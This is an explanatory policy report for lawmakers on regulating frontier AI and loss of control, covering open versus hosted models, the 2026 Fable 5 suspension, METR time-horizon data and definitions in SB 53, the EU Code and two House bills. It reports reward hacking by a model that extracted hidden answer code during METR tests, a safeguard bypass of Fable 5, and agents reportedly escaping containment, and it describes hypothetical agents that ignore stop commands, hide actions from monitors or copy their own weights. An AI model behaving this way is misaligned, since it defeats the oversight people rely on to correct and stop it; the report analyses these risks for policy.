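# Legal checks on AI that may escape human control, and how lawmakers can keep pace

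## What does a lawmaker need to know about AI before regulating it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as writing, diagnosing an illness or programming a computer. Much of the law on AI deals with familiar harms like biased hiring or fraud. A smaller and newer set of laws deals with loss of control, when the people responsible for an AI system can no longer reliably constrain, correct or stop it. These laws apply mostly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, and to frontier developers, the few companies that train them. As of autumn 2026, the United States has no comprehensive federal statute on frontier models, but several states have passed their own, and the European Union has begun to enforce its rules on general-purpose models.

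A lawmaker can manage with few technical facts about AI. Most of them help establish who can stop a given system, and until when.

### Training and weights

Programmers of ordinary software spell out what the computer should do in each case, whereas developers of modern AI have the computer derive a rule from examples. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for California legislators, describes this training as an optimisation problem. The model can be written as a function f(x; w), where x is the input and w is a very long list of numbers called weights. The training program takes an example x with a known answer y, compares f(x; w) with y, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the difference. For a language model, x is a stretch of text and y is the word that comes next.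 After billions or trillions of examples, the developer stops training and keeps w. The weights are valuable because anyone with a copy can run the model.

Building a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. In a second stage, post-training, the developer rewards the outputs it wants and penalises the others. Lawmakers often identify frontier models by their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, written as a power of ten such as 10^26. This measure is rough because developers now get much of their improvement from post-training and from extra computation when a model is used.

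The program code around the weights is fairly generic, so an inspector who reads it learns little about what the model will do. Dakota Digital Review's *Promise and Peril*, a primer for legislators, gives the example of face recognition, where the user cannot tell whether the network matched two photographs by the ear lobes or by the background. In at least one notable case it was the background. The California paper describes an error in a hospital model that could have killed people. The hospital trained several models on the records of 15,000 pneumonia patients to find out who was most at risk, and one of the most accurate models recommended outpatient care for asthmatics. Asthmatics with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because doctors knew the danger and automatically gave them more care. Testing caught the error, but reading the program would not have, because nobody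 had written an instruction about asthma.

A regulator would therefore learn very little from requiring developers to hand over source code, and more from requiring them to test their systems, admit outside testers and report failures. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. Researchers have early tools for examining the computations inside a model, and in one proof of concept these helped evaluators identify harmful behaviour. Few developers use them so far, and nobody has established that they work as well as other ways of testing.

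### How a model becomes an agent

A language model takes in text and puts out text. It becomes an AI agent when developers add software, called scaffolding, that connects it to tools such as a browser, a code interpreter or a company's files. Suppose a user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Denver. The model puts out a search command, and the scaffolding runs the search and adds the results to the model's next input. The model then puts out another command, and the loop continues until the agent buys the ticket or an error stops it. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, by May 2025 people had tried agents with some success on tasks including online shopping, software development, cyberattacks and controlling robots.

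A chatbot's mistake has to be acted on by a person before it does anything beyond the screen, but an agent may have acted on its own mistake before anyone reads about it. Giving a model tools also changes its risk without changing its weights, so a law that covers only the model's developer would miss the firm that connects a harmless chatbot to its payment system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that existing risk standards rely on boundaries between development, testing and operation that agents blur, and that tests before release poorly predict what an agent does at run time.

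A legislature could require a person to approve each step, but the more control people keep, the less they gain from a machine that acts instantly. Dakota Digital Review calls this the "centaur's dilemma." A program that defends a network against intruders is useless if it has to wait for a person's approval, but nuclear weapons should not be given the same freedom. Rules on human oversight, meaning a person's ability to understand, correct or overrule the output, therefore have to differ by use.

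### One model, from chip to courtroom

Suppose a hospital will eventually use a frontier model to sort patients in its emergency department. The developer first needs chips to train the model, and a law can bind the firms that make, export or rent out that hardware. The law acts before the model exists, so there is nothing to undo. If the government refuses an export licence for the chips, the training run does not happen, at least not in the country they were meant for. This control is weakening, though, because developers can now spread training over many data centres or train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that many projects depend less than before on large central facilities.

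During training, the developer is the obvious party to regulate. A statute can require it to notify an authority, follow a written safety framework, or guard the model's weights. Stopping at this stage costs mainly money, since the developer can halt the run or delete the weights while no outsider has a copy. Theft would make those steps ineffective, because the developer cannot recall a stolen model. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of weight theft, but research suggests that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

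Before selling a model, the developer may use it inside the company, for example for programming and research. Ordinary law is arguably weakest during this internal deployment, because product law mostly applies once a product reaches the market, and outsiders may not know the model exists. The developer can still switch the model off, but may not be able to undo what an agent has already done with its tools.

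More parties become involved when a model is released: the cloud companies that host it, the websites that distribute its files, the firms that build products on it, and the organisations that use it, such as a hospital. EU law splits the duties between the provider, who puts a system on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's summary of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must, before selling it, assess and reduce risks, use good data, explain the system's limits and design in human oversight. The deployer must then have people monitor the system in use, and both must report serious incidents.

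A hospital can stop using a bad tool within the hour, but it cannot go back to the patients. In 2017 hundreds of American hospitals took up a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had done well in internal tests. A 2021 study that the committee cites found that it missed two thirds of the cases. (The tool was a narrow statistical predictor, far simpler than a frontier model, and it still took years for outsiders to find out.)

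After someone is hurt, the law can only compensate the victim or punish those responsible. A court can order the hospital, the vendor or the developer to pay damages, depending on whose fault the claimant can prove. Fault is harder to prove with open-weight models, whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe models that pass between many parties, often in several countries, each of whom may have changed the model.

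### Why a hosted model can come back and an open one cannot

When a developer hosts a model, the weights stay on servers that it owns or rents, and users send requests over the internet. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the host can still monitor use, limit or revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, and discontinue the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o. After OpenAI updated the model in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version.

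A larger case began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic, an American frontier developer, released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government directed the company on 12 June to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everybody because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and the next day Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that Fable 5 was again available worldwide.

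Whether the models should have been withdrawn is disputed. The withdrawal was prompted by a technique that Amazon researchers had used to get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says its own tests show that weaker models could find the same ones. In practical terms, though, the withdrawal worked. Anthropic cut off a model that it described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and restored it less than three weeks later. But Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warned that businesses with Fable 5 built into their tools might lose service even if their American staff raised no access issue of their own.

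No such switch exists for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published in August 2025. Casper and colleagues put its downloads from the hosting site Hugging Face at over 3 million a month. If OpenAI found a serious flaw in it tomorrow, Hugging Face could remove the file, which would stop many casual users. But every existing copy would still work, and its holder could pass it on. Holders can also retrain a model or strip out its filters. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

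Open-weight models can have serious capabilities. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's own pre-release test, in which gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below a frontier closed model on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk. Publishing weights is not reckless in itself, since it lets hospitals run a model on their own machines and keep patient data in the building, researchers study it without asking permission, and small language communities adapt it. But because publication can't be undone, the whole legal decision has to be made before release. A developer can soften this by giving access first to auditors and then to gradually larger groups of users, though the last stage is still final.

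Hosting a model is also an incomplete safeguard, because other people can train a partial imitation of it on its outputs, a process called distillation. Someone may already have done this by the time the host withdraws the original.

### Statutes, rules, standards, orders and judgments

A government's legal instruments differ mainly in how quickly they can be adopted and how many people have to agree to them. A statute is slow and needs the most agreement because a legislature has to pass it, and it then binds everyone it covers until the legislature changes it. Examples include the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to disclose their safety frameworks and report incidents.

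Statutes usually leave details for an agency to fill in. The agency's rules have the force of law, but only within the powers the statute gave the agency. In the United States, the agency must ordinarily publish a draft and consider public comments before a rule takes effect, so rulemaking is not quick either.

A technical standard describes how to do a job properly, but by itself it binds nobody. In 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued an AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance on how to map, measure and manage the risks of a system. Guidance like this gains legal force when a statute, rule or contract makes compliance a condition of something. Legislators like this arrangement because engineers can revise a standard without a legislative vote, but it also gives the engineers a good deal of power.

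An emergency order requires a party to restrict, suspend or shut down a system for a limited time. The June directive to Anthropic did this through export controls, and Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known American use of those powers against a particular frontier model. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic complained that the letter did not give specific details of the security concern. A president uses an executive order, by contrast, chiefly to instruct the government's own agencies, as President Biden did on AI in 2023, and a successor can revoke it, as President Trump did in January 2025. A government can also make a request. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that OpenAI had also received one, to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A request has no legal force, but a company may feel pressure to comply if it has just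 seen a rival go offline.

Court judgments come last in time. A judge settles one dispute after the event, and higher courts' reasoning then guides later cases. Dakota Digital Review points out that courts, unlike legislatures, cannot choose to do nothing. Where no statute covers the use of copyrighted work to train AI, judges must still decide each lawsuit before them, and they may decide similar ones differently.

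### Two kinds of checks and balances

In debates about AI, "checks and balances" often means legal limits on those who build and use AI, such as testing duties, licences, shutdown orders and damages. It can also have its older constitutional meaning, the limits that the branches of government place on one another. The legislature sets an agency's powers and budget. The executive applies the law and, in some systems, can veto a bill. Courts can annul a rule or an order that goes beyond what the law allows.

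The directive in the Fable 5 affair was a check on a developer, Anthropic, which objected that the government itself had faced little check. Anthropic accepts that the state should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it wants that power to rest on a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. The company had revenue at stake, so readers may give its view less weight, but the problem remains. An official who can stop a dangerous system within hours can also act on bad evidence, or against a company that the government dislikes, before any judge has reviewed the decision.

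## Why does law fall behind AI, and by how much?

The June 2026 directive on Fable 5 took effect at once because it relied on existing export-control powers, but new law usually takes years. Legal scholars, notably Gary Marchant, call the gap between a fast technology and slower law the pacing problem. A new technology may fall under an old statute whose drafters never saw it, or under no statute at all. Courts are no quicker. In 2008, opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, asked the European Court of Human Rights to stop its start-up because they feared it could destroy the earth. The court refused an interim order, and a spokesperson said a decision on the merits could take several years.

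Even a very fast legislature would face a difficulty that the British scholar David Collingridge described. To avoid a technology's harms, people must foresee them while they can still change the technology, and they seldom do. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," as Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes him, and once the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that a technology's effects only become evident as people build it into products, use it widely and arrange economic life around it. Hundreds of hospitals, for example, had adopted the sepsis tool before outsiders found how many cases it missed.

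Faster legislation would shrink the pacing problem but would not ease Collingridge's dilemma, because legislators would be deciding with less evidence.

### How fast the technology moves

The best-known measure of AI's pace comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

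p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, p(t) is the agent's chance of success, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon.

The horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can do, not how long it can run unattended. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

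METR's estimate is 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. That is about 274 times as long, or eight doublings in three years.

The second figure is uncertain, and METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it was running out of these for the best models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66. If the true value was 5 hours, the horizon had grown about 86-fold since GPT-4; if it was 66 hours, more than 1,100-fold. Those figures imply a doubling every five and a half months or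 every three and a half, and either rate is fast by the standards of legislation.

Cheating also makes a model's time horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, the model exploited flaws in the tests, in one case extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those runs.

METR published its next round of results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations,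 its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

METR first estimated, in March 2025, that the length of tasks AI agents can complete was doubling about every seven months, and more recent estimates are nearer four. Suppose a member introduces a bill on the first day of a two-year Congress, written for agents that can complete an eight-hour task half the time. With a four-month doubling time, task length doubles six times in 24 months, a factor of 64. By the last day, agents can complete 512-hour tasks, about three months of a person's work, at the same success rate. With a seven-month doubling time, the factor is 2^(24/7), or about 11, and agents can complete tasks that take a person roughly two working weeks. Even on the slower trend, members voting at the end of that Congress would face a rather different technology from the one the bill was written for.

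### The European timetable

The European Union started regulating AI early but still fell behind. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Lawmakers then had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations.

| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | 40 |
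| February 2025 | Bans on certain practices apply | 46 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 52 |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | 64 |
| December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 80 |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply | 88 |

The law firm CMS (2026) gives the dates for the phases up to August 2025. The dates in the last two rows were originally August 2026 and August 2027, according to a comparison by FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. The EU moved them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. That was six days before the stand-alone duties would have begun.

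The stand-alone category includes software for screening job applicants and scoring credit. Its 16-month postponement is long enough for METR's horizon to grow 16-fold if it doubles every four months, or about fivefold if it doubles every seven. This compares only lengths of time, since many high-risk systems are narrow tools far simpler than the frontier models METR tests and may not have changed at the same speed.

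### Why longer tasks do not mean proportionally more danger

A 64-fold rise in task length does not mean a 64-fold rise in danger, because harm also depends on what an agent can reach and how well other people have defended it. An agent that completes a month of accounting in a sealed test may threaten nobody, while a much weaker one with access to a company's only database can delete it in seconds. A 50% success rate is far too low for a hospital, but may be enough for an attacker who can easily try again.

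METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, since they are self-contained and a program can score them. METR compares the agent with someone new to the job, such as a freelancer, who knows little of the background. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks these shortcomings make the graph almost useless for judging whether AI will replace workers or threaten humanity. He cites METR's own admissions that its tasks involve no other autonomous agents and seldom punish mistakes. Both omissions matter for loss of control, because a system evading its operators would face people trying to stop it, and one error might expose it.

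Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* goes further, using data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that the tasks AI can handle at these companies are far shorter than METR's trend suggests, and that the length of tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters had projected. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which had not released comparable detail.

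These objections weaken the horizon more as a measure of danger than as a measure of pace. Lawmakers can use it mainly as a rough guide to how soon the facts behind a bill will go out of date. Even for that purpose, the slower workplace figures deserve some weight.

### Where the delay comes from

Legislative calendars account for some of the lag. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* noted in September 2026 that the House of Representatives had one week left to act before a break lasting until after the midterm elections. Members had introduced two relevant bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, on 23 July. If a bill hasn't passed by the end of a Congress, it lapses and members must reintroduce it in the next one.

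But lawmakers can move faster when they agree. The EU took 40 months to bring the AI Act into force and only about eight, from November 2025 to July 2026, to postpone part of it through the Omnibus. The Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. According to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, the ban starts on 2 December 2026, little more than four months after the Omnibus was published.

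Lawmakers also know less than the companies do. On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, including models that Anthropic had not released, one of which had finished training in July. Legislators who studied only the products on sale would therefore have been looking at older technology.

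Even that report left outsiders with little to check. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, and evaluators such as METR get access at the companies' discretion. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even specialist organizations are short of expertise. METR needs at least a week or two to measure one model's time horizon, and in early September 2026 it still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a measurement. The European Commission gave unfinished technical standards, which companies needed in order to comply, as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

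It is hard to say how much lobbying matters, because a bill that a company has quietly stalled looks much like one that legislators could not agree on. European business leaders openly asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act in a July 2025 letter. The American record is more mixed. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI publicly supported slower development, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. The companies' lobbyists may have asked for something different in private.

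Finally, people disagree about what is coming, and reforming parliamentary procedure won't settle that disagreement. Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, a rapid feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems. Mother Jones also quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking personally, who sees a "reasonable chance" of a disaster that kills very large numbers of people within six months. The magazine calls such near-term predictions outliers, and reports that even people worried about extreme risks mostly expect them to be a few years away.

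### Waiting or acting early

Opponents of new statutes reply that much of the necessary law already exists. Using a chatbot to commit fraud is still illegal, and a negligent hospital can't excuse itself by blaming its software. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, argued along these lines in March 2026 when he said Congress would use "existing structures" for its safeguards (Fox News, *Johnson says US will win AI race*), though he also wanted a single national framework.

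The reply is right about many familiar harms, and the Fable 5 directive shows that old powers can work quickly. But it also shows that they can fit AI badly, since an order about foreign access cut off Americans too. Ordinary law leaves a larger gap when companies deploy AI internally. A victim can sue over damage, but lawsuits do little to help an official find out in advance what a company is training.

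Johnson made the fullest case against legislating quickly on 13 September, the day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) reports his view that companies could halt their work whenever they liked, that they had no consensus on the right guardrails, and that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the companies. He accepted that some guardrails were necessary and said he would recall the House "if we had a solution". His main objection was to an emergency moratorium, which he said on CNN would let China overtake the United States. TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* reports the interviewer's reply that nobody would accuse Congress of racing to do anything about AI. On 29 September, *'I hope it's voluntary'*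 (Stan, 2026) reported that Johnson hoped the guardrails would be voluntary.

Some of these arguments are persuasive. A badly drafted moratorium could stop useful work and leave foreign developers free to continue, and the EU did legislate early, then had to amend its AI Act before much of it applied. But the China argument has much less force against a duty to report accidents, which would hardly slow a company down. Congress regulates aircraft and medicines without knowing how to make them, by hiring people who do. A company that voluntarily stops alone may lose ground to its rivals, which is a reason to want a common rule.

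Waiting for consensus also runs into Collingridge's dilemma, since agreement may come only after the technology has become hard to change. Collingridge preferred decisions that people can correct later. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* critically reviews his ideas and connects them with incrementalism, the practice of proceeding in small steps. For AI, this favours early rules that gather information, because a legislature can repeal a reporting duty but a developer can't recall published weights. It also favours waiting longer before setting detailed technical requirements, which are expensive to comply with and likely to go out of date. Rules are harder to reverse in practice, because companies build compliance departments around them and legislatures rarely repeal them. Still, a reporting duty that turns out to be useless wastes some money each year, and in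 the meantime it gives lawmakers evidence they would otherwise have to ask companies for.

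## Which AI risks could escape human control, and how does law define them?

A duty to report accidents works only if companies can tell which events to report, and loss of control is hard to define. In aviation the phrase can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flightpath, and in the nuclear industry that someone has lost a licensed radioactive source. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, searched these and other industries for a definition that AI policy could borrow, and found none. They fear that officials without a definition will raise the alarm over trivial events and miss early signs of serious ones. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that researchers often write about losing control of AI without explaining what having control would mean.

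People lose control of an AI system when they can no longer reliably notice its errors, stop it and repair it, whether the cause is a software bug, a badly chosen goal or somebody's bad intentions. In an ordinary malfunction, the system produces something nobody wanted, but people notice the error, stop the system and repair it. In misuse, the system does what its user wants, as when a fraudster clones a voice, and the police can go after the user. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the International AI Safety Report lists loss of control under malfunctions, beside reliability problems such as misleading medical advice, and treats misuse separately. The categories can overlap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that people could also lose control by deliberately releasing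 a highly autonomous system. Whoever did so would be misusing AI, and might then be unable to regain control of it.

### Five routes

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a distinction between active and passive loss of control. Loss of control is active when a system circumvents or opposes human oversight, and passive when people hand important decisions to AI because they trust it or because competition pushes them to.

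The simplest active route to losing control is an agent that acts against its instructions. Suppose a company tells an agent to speed up a database without touching customer records, and the agent deletes old records because that is the quickest way. This is an ordinary malfunction if an engineer notices, stops the agent and restores a backup, but the company has lost control if the agent keeps going after the stop command or has moved its work to an account the engineer can't close.

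An agent can also hide its conduct from monitors. This is dangerous even if the agent does nothing else wrong, because people rely on what they can see to correct a system. An agent that conceals its actions removes the records an investigator would need, whereas a crashed logging program loses records more or less at random. If an employee tells the agent to hide a fraud, the concealment is misuse and the employee is responsible.

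A third way to lose control of a model is for copies to spread that nobody can recall. This can happen through publication, theft, or self-exfiltration, in which a model transfers its own weights out of secure storage. A person who downloads or steals a model may fully control that copy, so only the developer and the state have lost control, and any crime the person commits with it is misuse. If a model copied itself to an unmonitored server, no human would control that copy.

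Human review can also be too slow for AI that improves AI. Suppose agents make c changes a day to the software that trains a company's next model, and engineers can properly review r of them. If the company accepts every change anyway, to keep up its speed, the number that nobody has read after t days is

(c − r) × t

At 1,000 changes and 200 reviews a day, 8,000 changes are left unreviewed after ten days, and some of them may alter the tests the next model has to pass. If the next model works faster, the number of daily changes rises while the number of reviews stays the same. This can go wrong even if every agent obeys and nobody intends harm. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, warn that people can lose control in this setting gradually, without a single dramatic failure.

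The slowest route is gradual dependence on systems that people can no longer do without. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) describes pathways ranging from rapid self-exfiltration to gradual disempowerment, in which people keep the formal right to decide but have less and less real influence. For example, a hospital might buy software to plan its beds and staffing. If the software does well, managers may stop checking its plans, staff who knew how to do the job may retire, and rival hospitals may cut costs in the same way. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern, based on research that included 14 expert interviews. As agents prove useful, operators review their outputs less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and unintentionally give them more authority.

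Bollinger and colleagues regard an agent that oversteps its limits inside an institution as a nearer threat than one that escapes, because today's AI is already capable of overstepping. They have not tested their framework on real cases because they know of no confirmed ones. Dependence alone is a weak reason for alarm. A hospital can't work without electricity, but it still decides which patient a doctor sees first. Dependence on software is more serious if the hospital can no longer make that decision without it.

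### Where researchers draw the line

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a scenario in which general-purpose AI operates outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, a system would need to have, at the same time, capabilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. In February 2026 the report found early signs of the relevant capabilities, but at levels too low to enable loss of control. It also noted that experts disagree about how likely such scenarios are.

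*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition because it separates catastrophes from lesser failures that need a different response. That makes sense for emergency planning, but the definition would be nearly useless as a trigger for reporting, because a company that waited until it was sure it could not regain control would report far too late.

Stix and colleagues prefer to divide loss of control into three degrees. They plotted 12 scenarios from the literature by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

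- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering and is difficult, though possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction.

An event stops being a deviation when its economic damage reaches roughly the level that US agencies use to identify national-level events. Stix and colleagues say none of their boundaries is exact. They used economic impact as a stand-in for both severity and persistence, so the two axes are less independent than they appear on the graph. They left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain for their method.

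In their account, loss of control could result from a system that pursues the wrong goal, which researchers call misalignment, or from one that breaks. Even a complete solution to misalignment would leave some risk, in their view, because nobody can guarantee in advance that a system will never break. A statute that mentions only wrong goals would therefore miss some of the events it was meant to cover.

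Carlucci and colleagues give the most practical definition, though only for internal deployment. A developer has lost control when its people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes to code, infrastructure, testing or deployment in time to prevent serious harm. The part about time amounts to an inequality:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until serious harm

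The published material they analysed includes a monitoring delay of 30 minutes. If a person then needs 20 minutes to understand the alert and 5 to stop the agent, the company can prevent harms that take more than 55 minutes to develop. It can't stop an agent from destroying the backups in 10 minutes, even if its off switch works perfectly. "Serious" and "reliably" remain matters of judgement, but a company can measure the rest.

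### What the legal texts define

California's SB 53 is the only enacted American statute among the five texts compared here, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy of it. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) to meet binding duties under the AI Act. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) are U.S. House of Representatives bills. The most detailed wording of the proposed ban on superintelligence comes from *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by its sponsors, Sanders and Casar.

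| Text | Main wording on control | Does it define "loss of control"? | Must harm occur first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | No | Yes |
| EU Code | Humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Yes, as a risk | No |
| FRONTIER Act | "Loss of control of such model" | No | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | Yes, as a "loss-of-control scenario" | No |
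| Superintelligence ban | Capabilities that "match or exceed" human ones across many tasks | No; it defines superintelligence | No |

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One way to meet this definition is for the model to evade the control of its developer or user, though neither text defines evasion. A fall in share prices doesn't count towards the $1 billion under the FRONTIER Act or, according to a California State Assembly analysis, under SB 53.

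The two texts differ more in their lists of "critical safety incidents". SB 53 lists loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. A single injury is enough, so this threshold is far lower than 50 casualties, but a model that escaped and hurt nobody would not meet it. The FRONTIER Act removes the injury condition for both loss of control and stolen weights. This would bring earlier warnings, but it would also make the lack of a definition of loss of control more of a problem, because a company would have to guess whether an agent that ignored one command was out of control. Carlucci and colleagues similarly argue that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code has a definition complete enough to guide consistent oversight.

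Both American texts also list deception, even if it injures no one. It counts only if the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that deceived only a hospital using it would not qualify under this item.

The EU Code has the clearest definition. It covers people losing the ability to do any one of three things, even temporarily: direct an AI, modify it or shut it down. The Code also names sources of the risk, including deception, self-replication and AI that autonomously creates or improves other AI. The definitions in SB 53 and the two House bills leave these sources out. Developers must assess the risk of losing control, but the Code's reporting deadlines depend on an incident's consequences rather than on loss of control.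 A developer has two days to report its model's involvement in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including self-exfiltration), ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm, such as harm to health or property.

The AI Kill Switch Act lists "covered incidents", which would count only if they occurred outside structured testing. They are interference with a lawful shutdown instruction; unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage; concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; and a loss-of-control scenario. The bill defines that scenario in terms of goals, and its examples include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without authorisation.

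A definition based on goals is both too wide and too narrow. It would cover a system that briefly pursued the wrong goal, even if an operator stopped it a second later. But it might miss a system that simply broke, because that system had no wrong goal, and the system would then count only after ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Proving what goal a system was pursuing is also hard with today's tools for looking inside models. An earlier Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues quote, is broader still because it includes any system that operates beyond its intended scope, which could describe a good deal of faulty software.

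The Kill Switch Act's exemption for testing is unclear about AI that escapes during a test. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that this happened within structured testing, while the government's lawyers could argue that the testing ended when the agents got out. The bill should specify whether the exemption covers such escapes.

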